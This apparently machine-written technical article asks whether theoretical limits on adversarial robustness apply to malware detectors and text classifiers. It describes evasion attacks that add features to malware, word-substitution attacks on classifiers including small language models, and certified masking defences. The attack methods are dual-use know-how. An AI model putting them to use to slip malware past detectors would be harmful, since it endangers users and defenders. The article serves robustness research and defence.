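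They first estimated how much space each class occupies by calculating the volume of the smallest box that contains all its images and is aligned with the directions in which they vary most. If the volume is exp(−λn) for n pixel values, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ). For the seed photographs, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the average side fell from about 0.45 to 0.05. The volume therefore shrinks at least exponentially with the number of dimensions.

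This makes the bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved for the continuous cube useless. The bound depends on a class's maximum density, which is at least 1 divided by the volume of the box, so it guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per pixel is greater than about λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that is about 0.25, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey. Actual attacks succeeded with a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

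The volume estimates are rough. Each class of seed photographs has only 300 originals, so the researchers rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed them to make at least 30,000 images per class and fill out the box. But 30,000 is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of a 96 × 96 pixel image. A box fitted to so few points is probably too thin in many directions, so the rise in λ may be partly an artefact. The conclusion about the bound is much safer, because λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to apply to the changes attackers actually make.

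They then attacked 192 networks, covering four architectures with four training or defence methods at each of four resolutions on each data set. For each network, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, converted to a typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

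| Images | Average box side, 32 × 32 | Average box side, 96 × 96 | Change needed, 64 × 64 | Change needed, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.45 | 0.05 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food | 0.44 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Synthetic pictures | 0.28 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The classes become more localised as the resolution rises, which should leave more room for robust classifiers, but the networks become easier to fool, in the sense that a smaller change per pixel is enough. The total straight-line distance to an adversarial example increases by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, but it would have increased by a factor of about 6 if the change per pixel had stayed the same, because there are 39 times as many pixel values. The theory for uniform data predicts a roughly constant distance, so the networks behave somewhat as if it applied, even though its assumptions fail.

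High dimension alone can't be forcing this trend. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the resulting 64 × 64 image to a smaller network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling the combination would take at least as large a change as fooling the smaller network. The combination would lose the fine detail that usually makes high-resolution networks more accurate on unaltered images. This suggests the extra vulnerability comes at least partly from how networks use that detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. They also didn't test whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a test they consider generally intractable for real images.

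## Do malware detectors inherit the limit?

Many malware detectors, programs that try to recognise harmful software, take a string of bits as input. Each bit records whether the software being checked has a certain feature, such as a permission it requests, a system function it calls or a network address in its code. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, describes these bit strings as still the dominant representation in the field.

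DREBIN, a widely used collection of 129,013 Android apps, includes 5,560 malicious ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) uses the dataset's 545,333 features, more than half of which are network addresses that mostly occur in a single app. The average app has 48 features, and the average malicious app has 62.

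These data violate every assumption behind the √n limit:

| Assumption of the theorem | Malware data |
|---|---|
| Every bit is a fair coin toss | An average app has 48 ones among 545,333 bits |
| A bit can flip in either direction | Adding a feature rarely harms a program, but removing one may break it |
| Every flip costs the same | Anyone can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program, but hardly anyone can forge one |
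| Every string is a possible input | Features come in bundles, and many strings match no working program |

### Sparse vectors

For 545,333 uniformly random bits and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs are within about 859 flips of an error. This limit is meaningless for apps, because an average malicious app has only 62 features, so 62 flips turn it into the all-zeros string.

The limit also depends on how many features the designer chooses to record. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) uses 1,461,078 features, for which the uniform limit is about 1,400 flips. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) keeps only 10,000, for which it is 117. Adding very rare features raises n without making apps harder to alter.

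For sparse data, the number of changes needed to reach an error should be compared with the number of features a program typically has. Suppose there are 10,000 possible features, each present independently with probability 1%. The number present then has mean 100 and standard deviation √(10,000 · 0.01 · 0.99), or about 10. If a detector errs on the 1% of programs with the fewest features, which have about 77 or fewer, a median program is about 23 changes from an error instead of 117, but those changes amount to 23% of the features it has.

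No other error region of the same probability can be much further away. Freedman's inequality refines McDiarmid's by using the variance of the shift that each bit causes in the expected distance to the error region. This variance is at most 0.01 · 0.99 for a feature this rare, compared with 1/4 for a fair bit. If V is the sum of these variances, the distance is at least t below its average with probability at most exp(−t²/(2V + 2t/3)), and the same bound holds above the average. Here V is at most 99, so the average distance is less than 32. At least half of all programs are within 12 more changes than that, so 44 changes are enough to move half of all programs into any error region of this probability.

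V is at most the average number of features present. So if the features of DREBIN's malicious apps were independent, V would be at most 62. Then, for any detector that missed 10% of these apps, at least half of the apps would be within 28 feature changes of a vector that the detector misses.

However, the features are far from independent. If they were, the middle half of malicious apps would have between about 57 and 67 features, but the actual range is 35 to 83. With dependence this strong, the figure of 28 is only a rough comparison and doesn't limit what a detector could achieve.

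### Attackers who can only add features

An attacker needs a malicious program to keep working after the changes, so Grosse and colleagues allowed only additions, as did many later researchers. If the altered program does the same harm, its correct label is still "malicious". For detected malware, all the definitions of an adversarial example therefore agree that an attack succeeds exactly when the detector's output becomes "benign".

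Harper's conclusion fails for an attacker who can only add ones, even on uniformly random bits. Let the error region be the strings with at most n/2 − 1.16√n ones, which have a total probability of about 1%. With 10,000 bits, an attacker who can flip bits either way can reach this region from half of all inputs with about 117 flips. An attacker who can only add ones can never reach it from outside, because the number of ones can't fall, so the risk stays at about 1% for every budget.

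The protection depends on the shape of the error region. If the errors are the strings with at least 5,116 ones, which have the same probability, about 117 additions are enough to reach an error from half of all inputs. The same is true of any region of that probability in which adding ones to a member always gives another member. If y is the member nearest to an input x, the string with a 1 wherever x or y has one is also in the region. That string is no further from x than y is and can be reached from x by additions alone, so Harper's bound applies in full.

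If the errors are scattered at random over 1% of the cube, changing a single 0 to a 1 is still almost always enough to reach an error, because a typical string of 10,000 bits has about 5,000 zeros to choose from.

### Detectors that additions cannot evade

A detector h is monotone if adding features never changes its output from "malicious" to "benign". Formally, h(x) ≤ h(x') whenever x' has a 1 in every position where x does. The monotone conjunctions in the earlier experiments are simple examples.

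Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotone detector from a collection of 1.1 million program files. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, had scanned them between 2011 and 2014. Incer and colleagues first examined 13 categories of features to see which changes an attacker could make cheaply:

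- They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the IP addresses a program contacts.
- They kept imported functions, because a program can easily import functions it doesn't need but can't easily do without those it uses.
- They reversed the feature for digital signatures, so that it equals 1 when a given trusted company has *not* signed the program. An attacker can turn this feature on by removing a signature, but can't easily turn it off.
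- They replaced counts with yes/no questions, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

About 100,000 of the 200,000 features remained. Incer and colleagues then trained a large set of decision trees, constrained so that turning on a feature could never lower the maliciousness score. To imitate real use, for each of five dates they trained on 500,000 scans from before the date and tested on the next 40,000.

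| Detector | Malware detected | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotone, reduced features | 61.9% | 1.0% |

Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It includes the losses from dropping features and from the monotone constraint, which the comparison doesn't separate. The gap was smaller when the detectors were out of date. Trained on data up to March 2013 and tested on programs from June 2014, the monotone detector caught 44% of malware and the ordinary one 47%, with both flagging around 4% of benign programs.

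Flagging a program if either detector flags it can avoid much of the loss in accuracy. One such combination caught about 73% of malware with a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and attackers can't hide those programs with the easy changes that Incer and colleagues considered.

The guarantee depends on correctly identifying which changes are hard for an attacker to make. Incer and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors could probably find another way to do what an imported function does, though it might not be trivial. If an attacker could remove features at will, any monotone detector that accepts a program with no features would fail against a typical DREBIN app after at most about 62 removals.

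Researchers have built monotone detectors in other ways. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) rules out negative weights in neural networks like those of Grosse and colleagues. If no weight is negative and every activation function is increasing, a larger input can't reduce the output. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs, so that further activity can't lower the estimated probability of malware. Microsoft has also described monotone models as a response to attackers who add features of clean software to malware.

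### What attacks on feature vectors achieved

Grosse and colleagues attacked ordinary neural networks trained on DREBIN. They allowed at most 20 additions, all to the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. Depending on the network, 35% to 84% of the malware it had detected passed as benign, after an average of 10.5 to 17.8 additions. Before the attack, one typical network flagged 1.3% of benign apps and missed 9.7% of malware. The attack hid 63% of the malware this network had detected, with an average of 14.5 additions.

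*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on Windows programs, representing each program with one bit for each of 22,761 system functions. An ordinary network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware. Four of the five add-only attacks raised this to 99.7%. The fifth, which could add at most one feature in each of 50 steps, raised it to 41.7%.

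They then trained networks on altered malware as well as benign programs. The best of these missed between 5.9% and 35% of malware under the same five attacks, while its false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. Another network missed only 6.4% under the attack it was trained on but 99.2% under a different one. Low evasion rates in such experiments can therefore result from testing only weak attacks, whereas the guarantee for monotone detectors covers every sequence of additions.

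### From a vector to a working program

A vector that evades a detector is useful to an attacker only if some working program has that vector. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish attacks in feature space, which change the vector, from attacks in problem space, which change the program. They list four requirements for the second kind:

- the attacker must have a way to make the change
- the program must still do what it did before
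- it must look plausible to a person
- the change must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

Adding code to obtain one feature usually brings in others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They proved that an attacker can modify a program to evade a detector only if some permitted change to its feature vector would evade it. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change to the vector exactly, which is possible for image pixels but rarely for software. So even if a theorem guaranteed an evading vector within a few flips, a program with that vector might not exist.

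The number of flips can also be misleading in the opposite direction, because one edit to a program may change many features. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, using two linear detectors, which add up a weight for each feature present. They used the original DREBIN detector and Sec-SVM, which spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Sec-SVM detected 69% of unaltered malware in the test set, compared with 90% for DREBIN.

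For both detectors, Pierazzi and colleagues' automated tool produced an evading version of every detected app it could process without a software error. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but the altered apps were similar in size and other overall statistics to those that evaded the original detector. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

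Training on altered vectors may not protect against altered programs either. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) compares Android detectors retrained on each kind of attack and reports a gap of up to 96%. The detectors retrained on altered vectors were less effective against real modified apps, and some were completely ineffective.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Robust Android Malware Detection Competition tested both kinds of attack. Entrants trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested the detectors on apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector could flag at most 1% of benign apps. In one track, attacks changed up to 25, 50 or 100 features in the vectors of 1,250 malicious apps, and in another they modified the apps themselves, changing up to 100 features.

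Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues won with DeepTrust, which runs each app through one neural network, then a second trained differently, and returns to the first if neither gives a decisive result. They report detection rates up to 266% higher than the next-best entrant's on altered vectors and up to 217% higher on altered apps. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the next-best entrant must have caught at most 27% of the altered malware in the first comparison and 32% in the second.

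In a separate experiment, a copy of one ordinary network was trained on altered examples. With 25 changes, the copy's detection rate was 247% higher than the original's, so the original caught at most 29% of the malware. The copy still passed more than 98% of benign apps. More aggressive settings backfired, and some of the resulting networks caught less than half of *unaltered* malware. Twenty-five changes is less than 2% of the uniform limit of about 1,400 for vectors of this length.

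Later work has concentrated on testing detectors properly. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) argue that a lack of comprehensive evaluation methods for binary features has limited what researchers know about these defences. *REPLICANT* covers 379,680 attacks on real Android apps, which it describes as the largest evaluation of its kind. It also proposes combining adversarial training with active learning, which updates the detector with newly labelled apps. It reports that the combined method keeps the robustness of adversarial training and the performance over time of active learning.

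*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) compares Android malware detectors trained on a single year of data with detectors whose training data grows each year, and measures their accuracy and robustness as the data age. Harper's theorem does not cover this drift, because it assumes that the inputs an attacker alters come from the same fixed distribution that defines the initial error.

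### Does the theorem explain the fragility?

For uniformly random strings, the ceiling is several hundred flips. A detector that fails after 15 additions is consistent with the theorem, but its failure is not evidence that the ceiling applies to malware. Even on uniformly random strings, a classifier can fail far below the ceiling, since a rule that copies one bit fails after one flip.

The experiments suggest that the detectors are vulnerable because of how they use their features. Grosse and colleagues tried to protect their networks by using only features from the manifest, which cut the number from 545,333 to 233,727. These were the features that their attacker could add, and the share of detected malware that the attacker could alter to evade the network rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues greatly reduced evasion by training on altered malware, and Incer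 and colleagues used a monotone constraint to eliminate evasion by adding features. Neither defense changed the distribution of programs, so the geometry of the data can't have forced the original networks to fail.

The strongest argument for a geometric cause is the estimate for independent sparse features. It implies that 28 changes are enough to reach an error from half of DREBIN's malicious apps, which is not far above the average of 14.5 additions that Grosse and colleagues needed. But the estimate allows removals as well as additions, and the spread in the number of features per app shows that the features are far from independent. The attacks on malware detectors measure only how far typical malware is from the errors of particular detectors. Testing for a geometric cause would require searching for the error region furthest from typical malware, as Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues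 did for images.

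## Do text classifiers inherit the limit?

The malware authors in these experiments mostly had to add features, but someone editing a text can put any word in any position. Classifiers usually receive a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Hamming distance between two texts of n tokens is the number of tokens that must be replaced to turn one text into the other.

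### The limit for independent tokens

The limit that Mahloujifar and colleagues proved for product spaces holds for vocabularies of any size. If the tokens are independent, McDiarmid's inequality gives the same bound as for bits, an average of at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2) replacements, whether the vocabulary has two tokens or 50,000. An error of 1% gives these limits:

| Tokens in the text | Average replacements needed, at most | Share of the text | Replacements that are enough for half of all texts |
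|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 34% | 10 |
| 200 | 21 | 11% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 68 | 3.4% | 95 |

A large vocabulary gives the attacker far more options, but the extra options don't always help. Suppose each token of a 200-token text comes from one particular half of the vocabulary with probability 1/2, and a classifier errs only on texts with at most 83 tokens from that half, which make up about 1% of all texts. Each replacement changes the count by at most 1, so the average text is about 17 replacements from an error, the same as for 200 bits.

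The limit is not very informative for short texts, because replacing seven words changes about a third of a 20-word sentence, and the result may have nothing to do with the original.

### What breaks the transfer

Words in real texts depend on each other. Weak dependence between neighbouring words would only increase the constant, but a text's language and topic affect all of its words at once. Suppose 1% of the messages a filter receives are in Portuguese and the rest in English, and the filter errs exactly when most of the words are Portuguese. A 200-word English message is then 101 replacements from an error, compared with 21 if the words were independent.

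A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 strings of length 200, and hardly any of them make sense. Even where the limit holds, the error it guarantees may occur on a gibberish string, which has no correct label to compare with the classifier's output.

Researchers therefore usually let the attacker replace a word only with a near-synonym, and the limit doesn't apply to such an attacker. If the vocabulary divides into separate groups of synonyms, a classifier can first replace every word with a fixed representative of its group. Its output is then the same whichever synonyms the attacker chooses.

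Replacing one word with "not" can reverse the meaning of a review and so change its correct label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a paper on attacking large language models used as classifiers, counts an altered sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its original meaning. This is close to the strict definition, under which the √n limit fails even for uniformly random bits.

An attacker can also insert or delete words. Deleting the first word moves every later word by one position, so nearly the whole text differs when compared position by position. This doesn't weaken the limit, because allowing more kinds of edit can only bring errors closer. But a defence's guarantee against word replacements alone need not hold against insertions and deletions.

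### Early attacks on text classifiers

An attacker who wants to change up to m words has too many combinations to try them all. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard for general classifiers, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They also looked for conditions under which a simple method comes close to the best combination.

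For a set S of words in the text, let f(S) be the highest score an attacker can give their preferred label by changing only words in S. The function f is submodular if adding a word to S never raises f by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in S. In that case, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the word with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows and nonnegative output weights, provided that the attacker uses only replacements that raise every filter's response. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit.

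Their practical attack paraphrases whole sentences first and then replaces words. It uses the network's gradient to find the five words that most influence the score, tries combinations of up to 15 paraphrases for each, keeps the best combination and repeats. With at most 20% of words replaced, it reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, from 93.3% to 16.5% on fake news, from 99.7% to 31.1% on spam and from 96.4% to 30.0% on Yelp reviews.

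In a 200-word text, 20% is 40 words, about twice the average limit of 21 for independent tokens. Results with fewer replacements are more informative. With at most 5% of words replaced and no sentence paraphrasing, the attack succeeded against a convolutional network on 39.7% of news articles, 12.9% of emails and 20.7% of reviews.

Lei and colleagues also showed five people 60 texts, half of them altered. The majority vote matched the expected label for every altered review and 80% of the altered emails, but for only half of the altered news articles, which is no better than guessing. This supports the attack on reviews much better than the one on news.

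*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that tries every permitted one-word replacement, keeps the few best texts and continues from those. A replacement had to keep the text's meaning, as measured by averaged word vectors, and the new text had to be about as probable as the old one under a language model. The attack replaced about 10% of the words on average and reduced an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 94.7% to 33.2%. Random corruption reduced it only to 94.5%.

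They ran the same search on DNA, where a text is a sequence of up to 400 symbols from a four-letter alphabet and the task is to recognise sequences that code for proteins. The attacker could make only changes that preserved the encoded protein, so the correct label stayed the same. Replacing 9–10% of the symbols reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

Ten percent of a 200-word text is 20 words, almost exactly the average limit for independent tokens. But Kuleshov and colleagues explain the attacks without geometry. In a large vocabulary, some words appear more often in one class of training texts by chance, and a classifier learns to treat them as evidence for that class. An attacker can then replace a neutral word with a synonym that has such an association.

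For example, suppose the training texts contain a million words in total, including 50,000 distinct words that have no real connection to the label and occur ten times each on average. By their formula, at least about 700 of these words will look twice as common in a given class. With 100 million words of training text, practically none will. A large vocabulary can therefore make a trained classifier fragile, even though vocabulary size doesn't appear in the limit, and more data can remove this weakness.

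### Attacks on language models

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attacks text classifiers built from language models. It assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted label and can submit at most 100 texts for each input. The attack first looks for a small group of words that keeps the label the same even when the other words change at random. It then replaces the words in the group with close neighbours from a table of word vectors, choosing replacements that keep the whole text as similar as possible to the original.

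One of their targets was Qwen2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned for each task. The table compares the results with the average limit for independent words, calculated from each classifier's error before the attack. The number of changed words is approximate because it is the reported share multiplied by the average text length.

| Texts | Average length in words | Error before the attack | Attack success | Words changed | Average limit if words were independent |
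|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 133 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.1 | 16 |
| Amazon reviews | 79 | 2.9% | 6.5% | 1.6 | 12 |
| Yahoo questions, ten topics | 151 | 36.0% | 46.2% | 1.8 | 9 |
| Movie reviews | 18 | 3.0% | 32.1% | 1.2 | 6 |

About a third of the short movie reviews needed roughly one changed word, far fewer than the limit of six. The low success rates on longer reviews don't show that errors are further away, because the attacker had only 100 attempts. That is too few to test even one replacement for every word of a 133-word review, and the method uses up to 80 of them to find the important words. Success rates rose when Liang and colleagues allowed more attempts.

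They also attacked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, another small model, without fine-tuning either model. The attack fooled Gemma 3 on 62.2% of movie reviews. On the Yahoo questions it succeeded against the two models 89% and 94% of the time, but we can learn little from those rates because the models had labelled only 20% and 24% of the questions correctly before the attack.

Some successful attacks may not cause the classifier to make a mistake. One review in the data begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", and the method picks out "hard" and "resist" as important. Liang and colleagues observe that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment. If so, the classifier is right to change its output. Their similarity score may miss such cases, because changing one word in 133 has little effect on a measure of the whole text.

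Longer texts can need many more changes. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a success rate of 97.16% for replacing words. In texts of about 1,972 words, the attack changed 4.8% of the words, or about 95, a smaller share than in shorter texts. The limit for independent tokens also shrinks as a share of the text, but it averages only 67 words for an error of 1%. Either the search missed closer errors, perhaps because its replacements were restricted, or the limit doesn't apply to these texts. We can't tell which from the success rate.

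Attackers can also misspell words. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) finds that deleting, inserting or swapping characters, or splitting a word in two, can change language models' predictions. It suggests this happens because their training data lacked such errors. Since models read text as tokens, changing one character can alter several tokens, and splitting a word can shift the position of every token after it.

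*Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested mild word substitutions, extra spaces and a short harmless phrase on a spam filter built from DistilBERT, a compact language model. The filter's spam scores mostly stayed high. The paper attributes this to the particular model, data and changes, and doesn't claim that such filters are robust in general. It didn't search for the words that matter most to the filter, so its result fits the finding of Kuleshov and colleagues that random corruption does little harm.

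### A vote over masked copies

A certified defence proves that a classifier's output for a particular text won't change under up to a given number of word replacements. *SAFER* (2020) provided these certificates for large pre-trained models such as BERT, using only the models' outputs. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, objected that existing certified methods assumed the defender knew how the attacker would choose synonyms. Their method allows any replacement. It adapts an image defence based on hiding random pixels, from Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019).

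1. Choose s of the n positions at random. Keep the words there and blank out all the others.
2. Classify what remains. Repeat this with many random choices and output the label with the most votes.
3. Suppose that an attacker has replaced d words. If the blanks cover all d of them, the copy is identical to the one the original text would have produced, so its vote is the same.
4. The blanks cover all d words with probability C(n−d, s)/C(n, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b positions out of a. Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. The attacker can influence at most a share Δ of the votes.
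5. With two labels, the winner can't change if its original share is more than 1/2 + Δ. With more labels, it is enough for the winner to lead every other label by more than 2Δ.

In practice the defender estimates the shares from a sample of copies and allows a margin for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of with certainty. For a text of 40 words with 36 blanked out in each copy, the calculation gives:

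| Words replaced | Copies the attacker can't affect | Share of votes needed with two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | more than 60.0% |
| 3 | 72.3% | more than 77.7% |
| 5 | 57.3% | more than 92.7% |
| 6 | 50.7% | more than 99.3% |
| 7 | 44.8% | impossible |

Blanking out more words protects against more replacements but leaves the classifier fewer words to read. *MaskPure* (2024) lists results for the method on AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics. Blanking out 80% of the words gave 92.0% accuracy and a median certificate of three words, and blanking out 90% gave 91.1% and five words. The paper also lists a median of one word when only 40% are blanked out, which can't follow from the argument above, because a replaced word would be visible in 60% of the copies, enough to outvote the rest.

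### Current certificates

Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the AG News texts against any five replacements. On SST-2, a collection of short movie-review sentences, they managed two. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, fill in the blanks with similar words and discard copies whose meaning has drifted too far. They used ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and compared the average number of certified replacements:

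| Method | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Random blanks and a vote | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

These certificates need qualification. In both methods in the table, a language model first cuts each text down to its most important words, and the certificate counts replacements in the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, and one edit might change which words the model keeps. The proof also requires the filled-in words to depend only on the visible words, but Wang and colleagues take synonyms of the hidden words from a dictionary. If the attacker changed a hidden word, the filled-in copy may no longer match the one made from the original text.

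Certificates are usually smaller than the number of changes that real attacks need. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on handwritten digits, the median certificate was 8 pixels, while the attacks they tried needed a median of 31. Because the certificates are small, a defended classifier can still fail often. Wang and colleagues tested their method on Vicuna, an open language model, against two earlier attacks that change words or their spelling. With their method, the attacks succeeded on 41.3% and 31.2% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 52.3% and 47.4% with random blanks.

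Recent defenses extend the idea beyond word replacement in text classification. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random blanks to defend models that rank documents. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random tokens instead of blanking them out. Deletion helps defend against inserted words, because a copy that has lost all of them could also have come from the original text.

### Why the certificates don't contradict the theorem

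The theorem gives an upper limit on the average distance to an error, while a certificate gives a lower limit on the distance from one text to a different output. If words are independent, a similar upper limit applies to changes of output, and the certificates are consistent with it. Liang and colleagues count about eight words in the average SST-2 sentence. If those words were independent and a classifier gave its two labels equally often, the average distance to the texts with a given label would be at most √(8 · ln 2/2), or 1.7 words. A text's distance to its own label is zero, so the average distance to the opposite label is the sum of the averages for the two labels, which would be at most 3.3 words. The average certified distance of 1.58 words is well below this.

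On longer texts, certificates could exceed the limit for independent words. Suppose each copy keeps a single word of a 200-word text, so the method is a majority vote over words. Replacing d words affects d/200 of the votes. If the votes were independent fair coin flips, the vote would typically be close and the average certificate would be about 5 words. In an enthusiastic review, 80% of the words might indicate the same label, and the vote would withstand 59 replacements. This doesn't contradict the theorem because the words of such a review are strongly dependent.

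A certificate can guarantee a mistake. Suppose a classifier is certified to keep labeling a review "positive" after any one-word replacement. If changing one word to "not" makes the review negative, the classifier must still output "positive", so the altered review lies in its error region.
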